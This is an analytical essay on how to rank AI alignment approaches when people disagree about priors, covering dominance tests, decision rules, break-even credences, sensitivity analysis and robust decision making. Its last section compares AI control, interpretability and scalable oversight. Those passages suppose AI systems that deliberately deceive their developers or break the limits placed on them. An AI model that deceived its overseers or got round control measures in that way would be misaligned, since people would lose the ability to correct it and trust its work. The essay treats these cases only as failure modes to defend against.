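Choosing which experts to survey and what to ask them are less visible ways to do the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that different wordings can produce very different answers. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Someone could ask about A in the wording that produces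 high estimates and about B in the wording that produces low ones.

The main safeguard is to fix the claims, wording, experts and exclusion rules before anyone computes a ranking, and to publish them with a date. Supporters of each approach should be able to nominate experts and add priors, but only before they know which priors would help them. Otherwise the losing side could search for a single prior that blocks the result. A funder who wants to keep every programme could also manipulate the result by allowing so many priors that no programme loses to another under all of them. Adding a prior should therefore require as much justification as removing one.

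Publishing the priors lets readers repeat the comparison with their own limits. The report should also name every excluded prior that would have changed the ranking and say how far the limits would have to widen before the ranking failed. In the first example, the report should say that X leads when B is at most 40%, and that the ranking would fail if the limit rose to 50%.

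## Computing which approach is ahead across a set of priors

Once people have fixed the set of priors, they can rank two approaches with arithmetic, and a spreadsheet is enough for most comparisons. They look for the prior least favourable to the approach that seems to be ahead, and check whether that approach is still ahead under that prior.

### Subtract before averaging

To compare X with Y:

1. Write down what each approach is worth in every state, on one scale, after subtracting its safety tax and any harm it does there.
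2. In each state, subtract Y's value from X's.
3. Find the lowest expected value of this difference over all the priors in the set. If it is above zero, X is ahead under every prior. If it is exactly zero, X is never behind but may tie.
4. Find the highest expected value of the difference. If it is below zero, Y is ahead under every prior. If the lowest is negative and the highest is positive, the two are incomparable.

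As an illustration, suppose there are two states, one in which AI progress is sudden and one in which it is gradual. People agree only that the chance of sudden progress is between 30% and 70%. Approaches M and N have these values:

| | Sudden progress | Gradual progress | Range of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| N | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| M minus N | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

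M is worth 0.1 more than N under every single prior, even though their ranges overlap. The overlapping ends come from different priors. M's lowest value, 0.62, assumes a 70% chance of sudden progress, while N's highest, 0.68, assumes a 30% chance. The comparison therefore has to use the difference between M and N under each prior, not their ranges.

M dominates N state by state, so ranking them doesn't require priors, but the same mistake is possible when priors do matter. For example, prevention is ahead for each of the ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report, even though the ranges for prevention and recovery across those reviewers overlap.

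If the values themselves are uncertain, a cautious test would use X's lowest reasonable value and Y's highest in each state. But if the same unknown affects both approaches, such as how bad a catastrophe would be, this test has the same flaw as comparing ranges. It is better to make the unknown part of the state, for example by splitting one state into two, one with a moderate catastrophe and one with a severe catastrophe.

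### Why only the corners need checking

Checking the priors at 30% and 70% is enough to tell whether one approach is ahead at every prior in between. A 40% chance of sudden progress, for instance, is a weighted average of the two ends, with three quarters of the weight on 30% and one quarter on 70%. The expected difference at 40% is the same weighted average of the expected differences at the ends, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

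The argument works for any number of states. A corner is a prior in the set that isn't an average of other priors in the set. If linear constraints define the set, it has a finite number of corners, and every other prior in it is an average of them. The lowest expected difference therefore occurs at a corner. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) points out that this is also why people can usually test for dominance one state at a time, because when every prior is allowed, each corner puts all the probability on a single state.

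Other sets from the previous section have corners that are just as easy to list:

| Set of priors | Corners to check |
|---|---|
| All priors | Certainty about each state in turn |
| Named experts and all their averages | Each expert's own prior |
| A best guess with a 10% share of any other prior | 90% best guess and 10% certainty about each state in turn |
| All priors that respect an agreed order of the states | Equal credence in the most likely state alone, the two most likely, the three most likely, and so on |

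Some sets have too many corners to list. If each of 20 states can have a probability from 0% to 10%, every corner gives 10% to ten of the states and nothing to the rest, and there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten. In such cases, people can use a linear program, a standard kind of calculation that finds the lowest value without visiting every corner:

minimize the sum of [probability of the state × difference in the state]

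The probabilities must be at least zero, add up to 100% and respect the limits people have agreed on. Many kinds of limit fit this form. "A has at least a 50% chance" limits the total probability of the states where A is true, and "A is at least as likely as B" compares two such totals. "C has at least a 60% chance if A and B are true" also fits, because it means the probability of all three is at least 60% of the probability of A and B. Independence doesn't fit, because it involves multiplying unknown probabilities.

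Seven approaches require 42 checks of whether one is ahead of another under every prior, two for each pair. *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) halves this kind of work by first sorting the options by expected value under any one prior in the set. An option can't beat a higher-placed one under every prior, because it isn't ahead under the prior used for sorting. This leaves 21 checks, which together give the full partial order. Finding only the undominated approaches can often take fewer. If the approach at the top of the list beats all the others, six checks are enough.

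### A shortcut for independent assumptions

If people set a separate interval for their credence in each assumption and treat the assumptions as independent, linear constraints no longer define the set of priors. The lowest expected difference still occurs where every credence is at one end of its interval. When all the credences but one are fixed, the expected difference is linear in the remaining credence, so it is lowest at one end of that credence's interval. Repeating this step for each credence moves them all to an end of their intervals without raising the expected difference.

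For example, suppose V works exactly when A and B are true, and W works exactly when A and C are true. People agree that A has a 20% to 90% chance, B a 60% to 80% chance and C a 30% to 50% chance. V's chance of working is then between 12% and 72%, and W's is between 6% and 45%. V's lead at each of the eight combinations of ends, in percentage points, is:

| | B 60%, C 30% | B 60%, C 50% | B 80%, C 30% | B 80%, C 50% |
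|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% | 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| A 90% | 27 | 9 | 45 | 27 |

V is ahead by at least 2 points under every prior in the set, although the two ranges overlap a great deal.

The shortcut fails if the assumptions might be related. If the chances of A, B and C are 40%, 60% and 50%, A and B might never be true together, while C might be true whenever A is. V would then have no chance of working and W would have a 40% chance. Checking only the ends of the intervals would miss this case, because the credence in A is in the middle of its range. Without independence, people need the linear program over the states.

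Multiplying a chain of conditional credences, like those in Carlsmith's argument, doesn't require the premises to be independent. Prevention's lead over recovery is the chance that the third premise is false, minus the product of the three chances that recovery needs. This lead is linear in each of the reviewers' credences, so when every premise has its own interval, checking the eight combinations of endpoints is enough to find the smallest and largest leads. One of these combinations is the prior from the previous section that puts recovery ahead by about 56 points.

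V would also stay ahead if averages of the independent priors were added to the set, even though the assumptions may be related under an average. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) notes that adding all the averages to a set leaves its lowest and highest expected values unchanged.

The number of combinations doubles with each assumption, from 16 for four assumptions to about a million for 20. A computer can check a million combinations quickly, but not as many as 100 assumptions produce. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. They studied scores that rank a machine-learning model's inputs by importance and that depend on assumed probabilities. On a real dataset,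 most rankings changed with the probabilities, even among the top three inputs.

### Four rules for shortening a list

With more than two options, people also need a rule for deciding which ones to keep. Troffaes compares several rules, using six bets on the coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Range of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
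| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Four of the rules give four different answers:

| Rule | What it keeps | Bets kept |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | Every option whose highest expected value is at least as high as each rival's lowest | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Undominated (or "maximal") | Every option that no single rival beats under every prior | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
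| Best under some prior (or "E-admissible") | Every option that has the highest expected value under at least one prior | 1, 2, 3 |
| Worst case (or "Γ-maximin") | The option whose lowest expected value is highest | 5 |

Interval dominance compares the bets' ranges of expected value, so it removes only bet 4, whose highest value is below bet 5's lowest. It keeps bet 6, although bet 1 beats bet 6 under every allowed prior. Bet 1 pays 0.1 less than bet 6 on heads and 0.3 more on tails, so it is ahead by 0.02 in expected value even when heads has a 70% chance. The undominated rule removes bet 6 because it compares the difference between the two bets under each prior.

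Bet 5 is undominated because each other bet is worth less than it under some prior. However, it is never the best of the six. As the chance of heads rises, the best bet changes from bet 2 to bet 3 and then to bet 1. The worst-case rule still chooses bet 5 because its lowest possible value, 2.35, is the highest of the six.

Three of the rules are nested. An option that is best under some prior is undominated, since no rival beats it under that prior. An undominated option is also not ruled out by interval dominance, because a rival whose lowest expected value was above the option's highest would beat it under every prior. The worst-case choice is always undominated, but it need not be best under any prior, as bet 5 shows.

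The rules also respond differently when people rule out some priors. Three of them can remove options but never bring one back, while the worst-case rule can switch to a different option. For example, if people learned that heads had at least a 50% chance, bet 3 would be worth at least 2.5, and the worst-case rule would choose it instead of bet 5.

With two options, an option is undominated exactly when it is best under some prior. With three or more, an undominated option may not be best under any prior, and checking only the corners of the set of priors is not enough to find out. For example, bet 2 is best at a 28% chance of heads and bet 1 is best at 70%, so checking only those two priors would wrongly suggest that bet 3 is never best. The test has to search the whole set for a single prior under which the option is at least as good as every rival. This takes one linear program per option,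 and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests running it only for options already known to be undominated.

Whether an option is best under some prior also depends on which other options are available. If bets 2 and 3 were unavailable, bet 5 would be best whenever heads had less than about a 59% chance. A partial order can't show this, because it contains only comparisons between pairs. A report on alignment approaches should therefore list separately the approaches that are best under some prior, along with the options it considered.

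### Approaches that are undominated but never best

The same thing can happen with approaches. Suppose again that sudden progress has a 30% to 70% chance, and consider three approaches with illustrative values:

| | Sudden progress | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Slow | 0 | 1 |
| General | 0.45 | 0.45 |

General is undominated because Fast is worth only 0.3 when sudden progress has a 30% chance, and Slow is worth only 0.3 when sudden progress has a 70% chance. But General is never best, because one of the two states always has at least a 50% chance, and the approach designed for that state is worth at least 0.5.

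An even split between Fast and Slow, such as tossing a fair coin to choose between them, is worth 0.5 in both states. It beats General under every prior, although neither Fast nor Slow does so alone. The split makes a difference only when General is worth between 0.3 and 0.5 in both states. If General were worth less than that, Fast and Slow would each beat it, and if it were worth more, it would be best under some prior.

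This is an example of a general theorem. If an option is never best under any prior in the set, then some mixture (a choice made with fixed probabilities) of the options that are best under some prior beats it under every prior in the set. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, traces the result to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proved a related theorem in the 1940s, and says the game theorist David Pearce rediscovered it in 1984. Pearce's version allows every possible belief. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove it for a restricted set of priors, which is the version needed here.

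The converse is easy to prove. If a mixture beats General under some prior, at least one of its options must also beat General under that prior, because an average can't be higher than the highest value in it. So if a mixture beats General under every prior, General is never best.

The theorem itself is harder to prove. Battigalli's proof uses a game in which one player picks a mixture of options, trying to beat General by as much as possible, and the other picks a prior, trying to keep that lead small. If the mixture is chosen first, the best choice is the even split, which leads by 0.05 whatever the prior. If the prior is chosen first, the best choice is 50%, where Fast and Slow each lead by 0.05. John von Neumann proved that the two leads are always equal in games of this kind. If General is never best, the lead is above zero when the prior is chosen first, so it must also be above zero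 when the mixture is chosen first. One mixture therefore beats General under every prior.

The theorem needs a set of priors that includes all the averages of its members. Suppose the set contains only two experts, one who gives sudden progress a 30% chance and one who gives it 70%, and that General is worth 0.6 in both states. Neither expert would choose General, because one expects 0.7 from Slow and the other expects 0.7 from Fast. But no mixture of Slow and Fast beats General for both experts, because the mixture's expected values for the two always add up to 1, and it would need more than 0.6 from each. Someone halfway between the experts would choose General, so leaving out the averages makes General look worse than it is. The same problem can arise when every prior in the set treats the assumptions as independent, because averages of such priors often don't treat them as independent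 and so are missing from the set.

The set of priors should also include its boundary. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three options that tie at one prior on the edge of the set. If that prior is left out, one of the options is not best under any remaining prior, yet no mixture beats it under all of them. In practice, this only requires writing limits as "at most 70%" rather than "below 70%".

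### When effort can be split

Whether a mixture counts against General depends on whether anyone can carry it out. A single coin toss that decides between Fast and Slow for every AI system has an expected value of exactly 0.5. But sticking to the result is difficult, because the toss leaves people with either Fast or Slow, and each could be worth as little as 0.3. Anyone who follows the worst-case rule would then want to go back to General.

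Using Fast on half the systems and Slow on the other half is also worth 0.5, provided each system can cause only a limited share of the harm. If one unprotected system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the split is worth 0, because half the systems are unprotected in either state. General would then be better than the split, assuming it works either on all the systems or on none.

Dividing a research budget is different, because half the money may not buy half the value. If half the budget gives Fast and Slow each 70% of their full value, the split is worth 0.7 in both states, which is more than the theorem guarantees. If each approach needs a large team before it produces anything, half the budget might give only 20%, and the split would be worth 0.2. The split beats General only if half the budget buys more than 45% of the full value.

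Standard decision theory avoids this complication by assuming that values add up and scale in proportion. *Nonlinear Desirability Theory* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2022) drops that assumption. For alignment research, it is safer to list each realistic division of the budget as an option with its own value in every state. Using two approaches together on the same system also needs to be listed as a separate option, because it is not a mixture of the two.

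A funder can drop General in one case even if nobody can split anything. Cheng and Börgers consider a person who narrows down a list of options, learns which situation they are in, and then chooses. This describes a funder who must decide now which approaches to keep available, but expects people to agree on a single prior before anyone has to choose. This funder needs only Fast and Slow, because one of them will be at least as good as General whatever the prior turns out to be. A funder who has to choose while the whole range of priors is still open can't use this argument.

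### When people agree only on an order

Sometimes people can rank the states from most to least likely but won't give any numbers. We can then test whether X is ahead of Y by keeping a running sum of X's value minus Y's in each state, starting with the most likely state. X is at least as good as Y under every prior that respects the ranking if and only if the running sum never falls below zero.

For example, suppose the differences are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.15:

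| State | Difference | Running sum | Corner | Expected difference there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.3 |
| Second | −0.1 | 0.2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.1 |
| Least likely | −0.15 | 0.05 | One third each | 0.017 |

X passes the test, although Y does better in two of the three states. The test works because each corner of this set gives equal credence to the one, two or three most likely states, so the expected difference at each corner is the running sum divided by the number of states included. But X's lead could be as small as 0.017, so a modest error in the values could reverse it.

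The result depends on the order of the differences as much as on their sizes. If the state where X gains 0.3 were only the second most likely, the running sum would start at −0.1 and X would fail. X would also fail if the last difference were −0.25, because the sum would end at −0.05 and Y would be ahead when all three states were equally likely. In that case, if people also agreed that the least likely state had at most a 25% chance, X would be ahead under every remaining prior, with a lowest expected lead of 0.0125.

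People are more likely to agree on how to order assumptions by probability than on how to order states. In the previous section's simplified example, X needs only A, Y needs only B, and A is at least as likely as B. The state where only A is true is therefore at least as likely as the state where only B is true. X leads by 1 in the first state and Y leads by 1 in the second, so the running sums are 1 and 0, and X passes. With more assumptions, ordering them usually leaves many states unordered, so people have to put the inequalities into a linear program instead of using running sums.

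Methods of this kind are well established. *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* derives a partial order of expected values from inequalities and bounds on probabilities. *Ranking with Partial Information* uses a similar method when people are unsure how much weight to give different criteria, and applies it to choosing materials for containing nuclear waste. The running-sum test also works for weights, so people who agree on which outcomes matter more, but not by how much, can use it to compare alignment approaches on several criteria.

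## Finding the credence at which a ranking flips

Two incomparable approaches must tie somewhere between the priors that favour one and the priors that favour the other. Once people find this tie, they only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below a particular number.

The credence at which a ranking flips is sometimes obvious. If X has a 56% chance of working, Z works exactly when D is true, and everything else is equal, the ranking flips when the credence in D is 56%. When the approaches also differ in what they achieve and how badly they fail, finding that credence takes a short calculation.

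### The break-even formula

Suppose that one approach, Ambitious, does a great deal of good if D is true and some harm if D is false. Another, Steady, does moderately well either way. (The values, and the credences in later examples, are illustrations.)

| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 80 | −15 |
| Steady | 50 | 30 |
| Ambitious minus Steady | 30 | −45 |

If p is the credence in D, the difference in expected value is:

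EV(Ambitious) − EV(Steady) = 30p − 45(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 60%, where both approaches are worth 42. Above 60% Ambitious is ahead, and below it Steady is. In general:

break-even credence = Steady's lead if D is false ÷ (Steady's lead if D is false + Ambitious's lead if D is true)

If the same approach leads in both columns, the ranking never flips. The other assumptions don't have to be independent of D, because each entry can be an expected value calculated from their probabilities given that D is true or given that D is false.

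The credence at which the ranking flips also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. A safety tax of 5 on Ambitious would raise it from 60% to 67%. If Ambitious instead caused a harm of 45 rather than 15 when D is false, the ranking would flip at 71%. Two people with the same credence in D can therefore rank the approaches differently if they assign different values to the outcomes.

Medical researchers call this kind of calculation threshold analysis. In *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* (2017), Phillippo, Dias and colleagues apply it to reviews that pool randomized trials of several treatments. For each trial, they divide the recommended treatment's lead over another treatment by the trial's influence on that lead. This gives the change in the trial's result that would make the two treatments tie. The smallest such change in each direction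 shows how much bias the recommendation can withstand and which treatment would be recommended instead.

The same division works for credences. For someone who gives D 70%, Ambitious leads by 7.5. Each percentage point of credence changes that lead by 0.75, so their credence can fall by 10 points before the ranking flips. Phillippo and colleagues point out that a trial with a high risk of bias matters little if it hardly influences the recommendation, and the same can be true of a doubtful credence.

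### Two credences, and chains of assumptions

When two credences are uncertain, the ranking flips along a boundary rather than at a single point. Suppose one approach is worth 100 if A is true, another is worth 60 if D is true, and each is worth nothing otherwise. The first is ahead when the credence in A is more than 0.6 times the credence in D, so the boundary is a straight line on a graph with one credence on each axis. If reasonable credences run from 40% to 70% for A and from 30% to 60% for D, the first approach is always ahead, because 0.6 × 60% is only 36%. If the credence in D could be as high as 80%, the line would cross the region of reasonable credences, so the ranking would depend on the prior and the approaches would be incomparable.

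When an approach depends on two assumptions, the credences at which the ranking flips form a curve. Suppose X works if A and B are both true and fails otherwise, A and B are independent, and a rival has a 30% chance of working. X is ahead when the credences in A and B multiply to more than 30%. Someone who gives A 90% must give B more than about 33% for X to be ahead, and someone who gives A 50% must give B more than 60%. If A gets less than 30%, X can't be ahead whatever the credence in B.

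An approach with k independent assumptions, each with credence r, has a chance of r^k. To beat the rival, r must be more than 0.3^(1/k), which is about 55% for two assumptions and 79% for five. If the assumptions might be related, this threshold could be too high or too low:

| Number of assumptions | Credence needed in each if they are always true or false together | If they are independent | However they are related |
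|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 55% | 65% |
| 3 | 30% | 67% | 77% |
| 5 | 30% | 79% | 86% |
| 10 | 30% | 89% | 93% |

The last column follows from adding up the chances that each assumption is false. If each of five assumptions has a 14% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 70%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 30%.

Small errors matter more in long chains if they all go in the same direction. With five independent assumptions at 75% each, the approach has a 24% chance and loses to the rival. At 85% each, it has a 44% chance and wins easily. Someone who is slightly too optimistic about each assumption could therefore get the ranking wrong.

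### How to read a flip

A flip matters if it lies within the range of reasonable credences. If reasonable credences in D run from 65% to 85%, Ambitious is ahead throughout, so the flip at 60% doesn't matter. If they run from 55% to 95%, the two approaches are incomparable. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* applies a similar rule to medical evidence. A recommendation is robust to the uncertainty in an estimate if it stays the same across the estimate's whole uncertainty interval. If it changes within the interval, it may not be robust.

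The size of the loss from a wrong choice matters just as much. In the range from 55% to 95%, choosing Ambitious when the right credence is 55% loses 3.75 in expected value, while choosing Steady when it is 95% loses 26.25. The partial order leaves the pair unranked across this range, but only the second mistake is serious. If every value in the table were a tenth as large, the flip would still be at 60%, but neither mistake would matter much.

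### Small changes that flip a ranking together

People often test a ranking by changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their best guesses, which can miss a flip. Suppose approach X works exactly when A and B both hold, and A and B are independent, each with a best guess of 80% and a reasonable range of 75% to 85%. X then has a 64% chance of working, and its rival has a 58% chance. Lowering either credence to 75% reduces X's chance to 60%, which is still above the rival's. Lowering both reduces it to about 56%, which is below the rival's.

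Testing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain this with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs and whose centre is the best guess. Moving one input at a time from the centre never goes outside the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent figure is only 0.25%, so the test leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

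The unexplored part includes the corners, where every assumption is at one end of its interval. When independent assumptions have separate intervals, X's lead is smallest at one of these corners. If the inputs affect the lead separately, analysts can add their effects. For example, two changes that each reduce a lead of 5 by 3 would together put X behind by 1. If the inputs multiply, they have to recalculate the lead for each combination.

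A flip at a corner isn't always a good reason to leave two approaches unranked, because giving each credence its own interval can allow combinations that nobody holds.

### A close result in an expert survey

Rankings can also flip when people change the weight they give to different criteria. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. For each area they knew, the experts rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The "importance" statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact). The "tractability" statement was that about $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

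Each area's score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. The areas in second and third place were almost level:

| | Importance | Tractability | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 9.00 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 9.00 |

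The two areas' ratings have the same sum. The gap of 0.03 exists only because O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the ratings, which gives a higher score to the area whose two ratings are closer together.

Giving importance more weight favours the deception evaluations. Multiplying every importance rating by 1.1 wouldn't change the order, because both scores would rise by 10%. In a product, the weight has to be a power, so the score becomes importance^w × tractability. The two areas tie when:

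w = ln(4.333 ÷ 4.25) ÷ ln(4.75 ÷ 4.667) ≈ 1.10

Weighting importance about 10% more heavily than tractability therefore reverses the ranking. The survey gives no reason to think equal weights are more reasonable.

A bigger problem is that only three people rated the first area and four rated the second. If one of the three had rated its importance a point lower, the first area would have fallen from second place to fifth. If one of the four had rated its tractability a point higher, the second area would have risen from third place to first. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and about a tenth took part. They say readers should treat the results as "directional".

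Other orderings are less sensitive to the weights. Both areas score at least as well as evaluations of AI's cyber capabilities on importance and on tractability, so no weighting puts the cyber evaluations ahead of either. "Improving evaluation robustness" scores 15.45, and "access control and interface hardening" scores 13.06. Access control scores much higher on importance, but it overtakes evaluation robustness only if importance gets about 75% more weight.

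However, access control would also overtake if its average tractability rose from 2.75 to 3.26. This could easily happen if the question specified a larger budget. O'Brien and colleagues say that access control and several other important areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes. A funder with $100 million should therefore ask about tractability again before using the ranking.

### Counting the priors on each side

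When many credences are uncertain, the boundary where the ranking flips is hard to plot or describe. An analyst can instead sample thousands of priors at random from the set and report the share under which each approach ranks first. This adapts stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a method for decisions with several criteria, which samples random weightings of the criteria instead of priors.

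*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) also describes a useful result of the method, the average of the weightings that put an option first. The equivalent for priors is the average credence among those that put an approach first, which shows what beliefs would justify choosing it. If we draw the credence in D uniformly from 55% to 95%, Ambitious comes first in 87.5% of the draws, and the average credence in those draws is 77.5%. Steady comes first in the rest, where the average is 57.5%.

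The 87.5% depends on how people make the draws, so it is not the probability that Ambitious is the better choice. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023) note in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* that analysts without information about a person's preferences often treat all weightings as equally likely. There is more than one way to do this, so it is less neutral than it may sound.

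For example, suppose again that X needs A and B and a rival has a 30% chance of working. If people draw the credences in A and B separately, each evenly from 0% to 100%, and treat the claims as independent, X comes first in about 34% of the draws. If they instead draw the chance that both claims are true evenly from 0% to 100%, X comes first in 70%. Choosing between these procedures means choosing a prior over priors, and people who couldn't agree on a prior have little reason to agree on that.

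Arcidiacono and colleagues propose working out the distribution from comparisons the decision maker has already made between some of the options. This could help one person choose consistently, but it is less helpful when several people are arguing about alignment approaches, because they may disagree about those comparisons too.

### Searching for scenarios where a strategy fails

In Robust Decision Making (RDM), analysts start with proposed strategies and look for the conditions under which each would fail. They run each strategy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then use statistical methods to find the few conditions that best distinguish the scenarios where it fails from those where it succeeds. People can use the results to improve the strategy, for instance by choosing warning signs to watch for and planning a response to each, and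 then test it again.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates RDM with a choice between carbon taxes, subsidies for low-carbon technology, and a combination of the two. The original study ran a model under 1,611 combinations of its 30 uncertain inputs. Taxes alone did best when climate damage was low and few obstacles slowed the spread of new technology. Otherwise, the combination did best. The researchers plotted the boundary between the two policies against the probabilities of high damage and of serious obstacles, so readers could find their own credences on the graph. They also searched the remaining inputs by computer for counterexamples and found none.

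RDM requires a model that turns assumptions into outcomes, though it doesn't require people to agree on probabilities. Nobody has a well-tested model of how different alignment approaches would perform on systems much more capable than today's. An RDM study could still expose weaknesses in a plan, but it could miss any failure the model left out.

*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the ambiguous criterion for calling a strategy robust as another limitation. One strategy might do well in the most scenarios while another has the least bad worst case. Counting scenarios also has the same problem as counting priors, because analysts can change the count by generating more scenarios of one kind.

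Several publications in 2026 recommended RDM for AI governance. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organizations would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between their plans. Organizations could take part without agreeing on how likely each scenario was.

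*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests robust decision making (RDM) as a way for governments to choose which emergency capabilities to build. The method favours capabilities that would be valuable in many possible futures, or that offer cheap protection against the most severe ones.

These are proposals for using RDM, and they don't show that it improves decisions about AI. Another proposal, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, calls for software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios for think tanks to test their plans against. Its author had not seen anyone do this kind of computational modelling in AI governance, and warned that think tanks using versions of the same model could make the same mistakes.

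### Which disputed claims are worth researching

A flip also helps people decide what to investigate. Consider someone who gives D a 70% chance and would therefore choose Ambitious. If research showed that D was false, they would switch to Steady and gain 45. They think there is a 30% chance of this, so learning the truth about D is worth 13.5 to them, before subtracting the cost of the research. The value is different for people with other credences:

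| Credence in D | Choice without research | Value of learning whether D is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Steady | 6 |
| 60% | Either | 18 |
| 70% | Ambitious | 13.5 |
| 95% | Ambitious | 2.25 |

The research is worth most to someone whose credence is exactly at the flip. Their two options have the same expected value, but one will turn out much better, and they don't know which. The people at 20% and 95% disagree most, but each expects to gain relatively little from the research because each is fairly sure what it would show. A funder undecided between their views has more reason to pay for it.

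Most research changes credences without settling the question. It can affect the choice only if some possible result would move a person's credence past the point where the ranking flips. Someone at 70% would need a result more than about 1.6 times as likely if D is false as if D is true. Someone at 95% would need a result almost 13 times as likely, so a small study might be useful only to the first person.

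The most disputed claim isn't always the best one to study when choosing between two approaches. Saltelli and colleagues describe using sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that contribute most to uncertainty, so that researchers can study them further. But an input can have a large effect on how well two approaches perform without affecting which is better. In the earlier example, V needs A and B, W needs A and C, and people disagree most about A. V's lead is the credence in A multiplied by the difference between the credences in B and C, so changing the credence in A can change the size of the lead but can't put W ahead. Research on A would help someone decide whether either approach was safe enough to use, but research on B or C would be more useful for choosing between them.

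## Where the ranking of AI control, interpretability and scalable oversight flips

The ranking of AI control, interpretability and scalable oversight depends heavily on the disputed probability that a serious AI failure, if one happens, involves deliberate deception. Control is meant for an AI system that is working against its developers. Oversight is more useful when a system isn't trying to deceive anyone but has learned to produce work that looks right and is subtly wrong. Interpretability could help in both cases, though perhaps less than control in the first and oversight in the second.

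### Why none of the three dominates

Control works if its limits hold against the model's abilities or, in the words of *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, if models "are not capable of subverting your safety measures". Interpretability works if readings of a model's internal activity stay reliable. Scalable oversight works if judging the AI's work, with AI help, is easier than doing it. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false:

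| Example | Limits hold | Readings are reliable | Judging is easier than doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model too weak to break its limits, which nobody can read, doing research that nobody can check | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| A model able to break its limits, which people can read, doing research that nobody can check | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| A model able to break its limits, which nobody can read, writing proofs that a computer can check | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

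Each approach therefore works in some state where the other two fail, and a prior that concentrates on that state puts it first.

Developers can use readings of a model's internal activity as part of control, which makes those two assumptions easy to confuse. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that some of the barriers around a model should work without any reading of it, because the model's own words, and the concepts that researchers extract from its internal activity, can misrepresent what it is computing. Control built from such barriers doesn't need reliable readings, but a version that depended on readings would need both assumptions and its own row in the table.

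Control and scalable oversight may also both assume that people can judge what an AI system has done. But recognizing a dangerous action is often easier than telling whether a piece of research is correct, so the two approaches need different versions of that assumption.

### A model with three approaches and one credence

Suppose every failure comes either from deliberate deception or from rewarded errors, where training rewarded subtly wrong behaviour. Let q be a person's credence that a failure, if one occurs, comes from deception. The table gives illustrative shares of each kind of failure that each approach would avert. The three approaches cost the same in this example.

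| | Deception | Rewarded errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.5q |
| Interpretability | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.05q |
| Oversight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4q |

Applying the break-even formula to each pair shows that oversight leads when q is below 44%, interpretability leads from 44% to 67%, and control leads above 67%. If reasonable values of q run from 50% to 60%, interpretability leads throughout. If they run from 30% to 80%, the three are incomparable.

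Interpretability is never far ahead. Its largest lead is 5 percentage points, at the 56% credence where control and oversight tie. It would lose even that if its deception figure were 0.36 or lower. The last column below shows what happens at 0.25:

| q | Control | Oversight | Interpretability (0.45) | Interpretability (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.325 |
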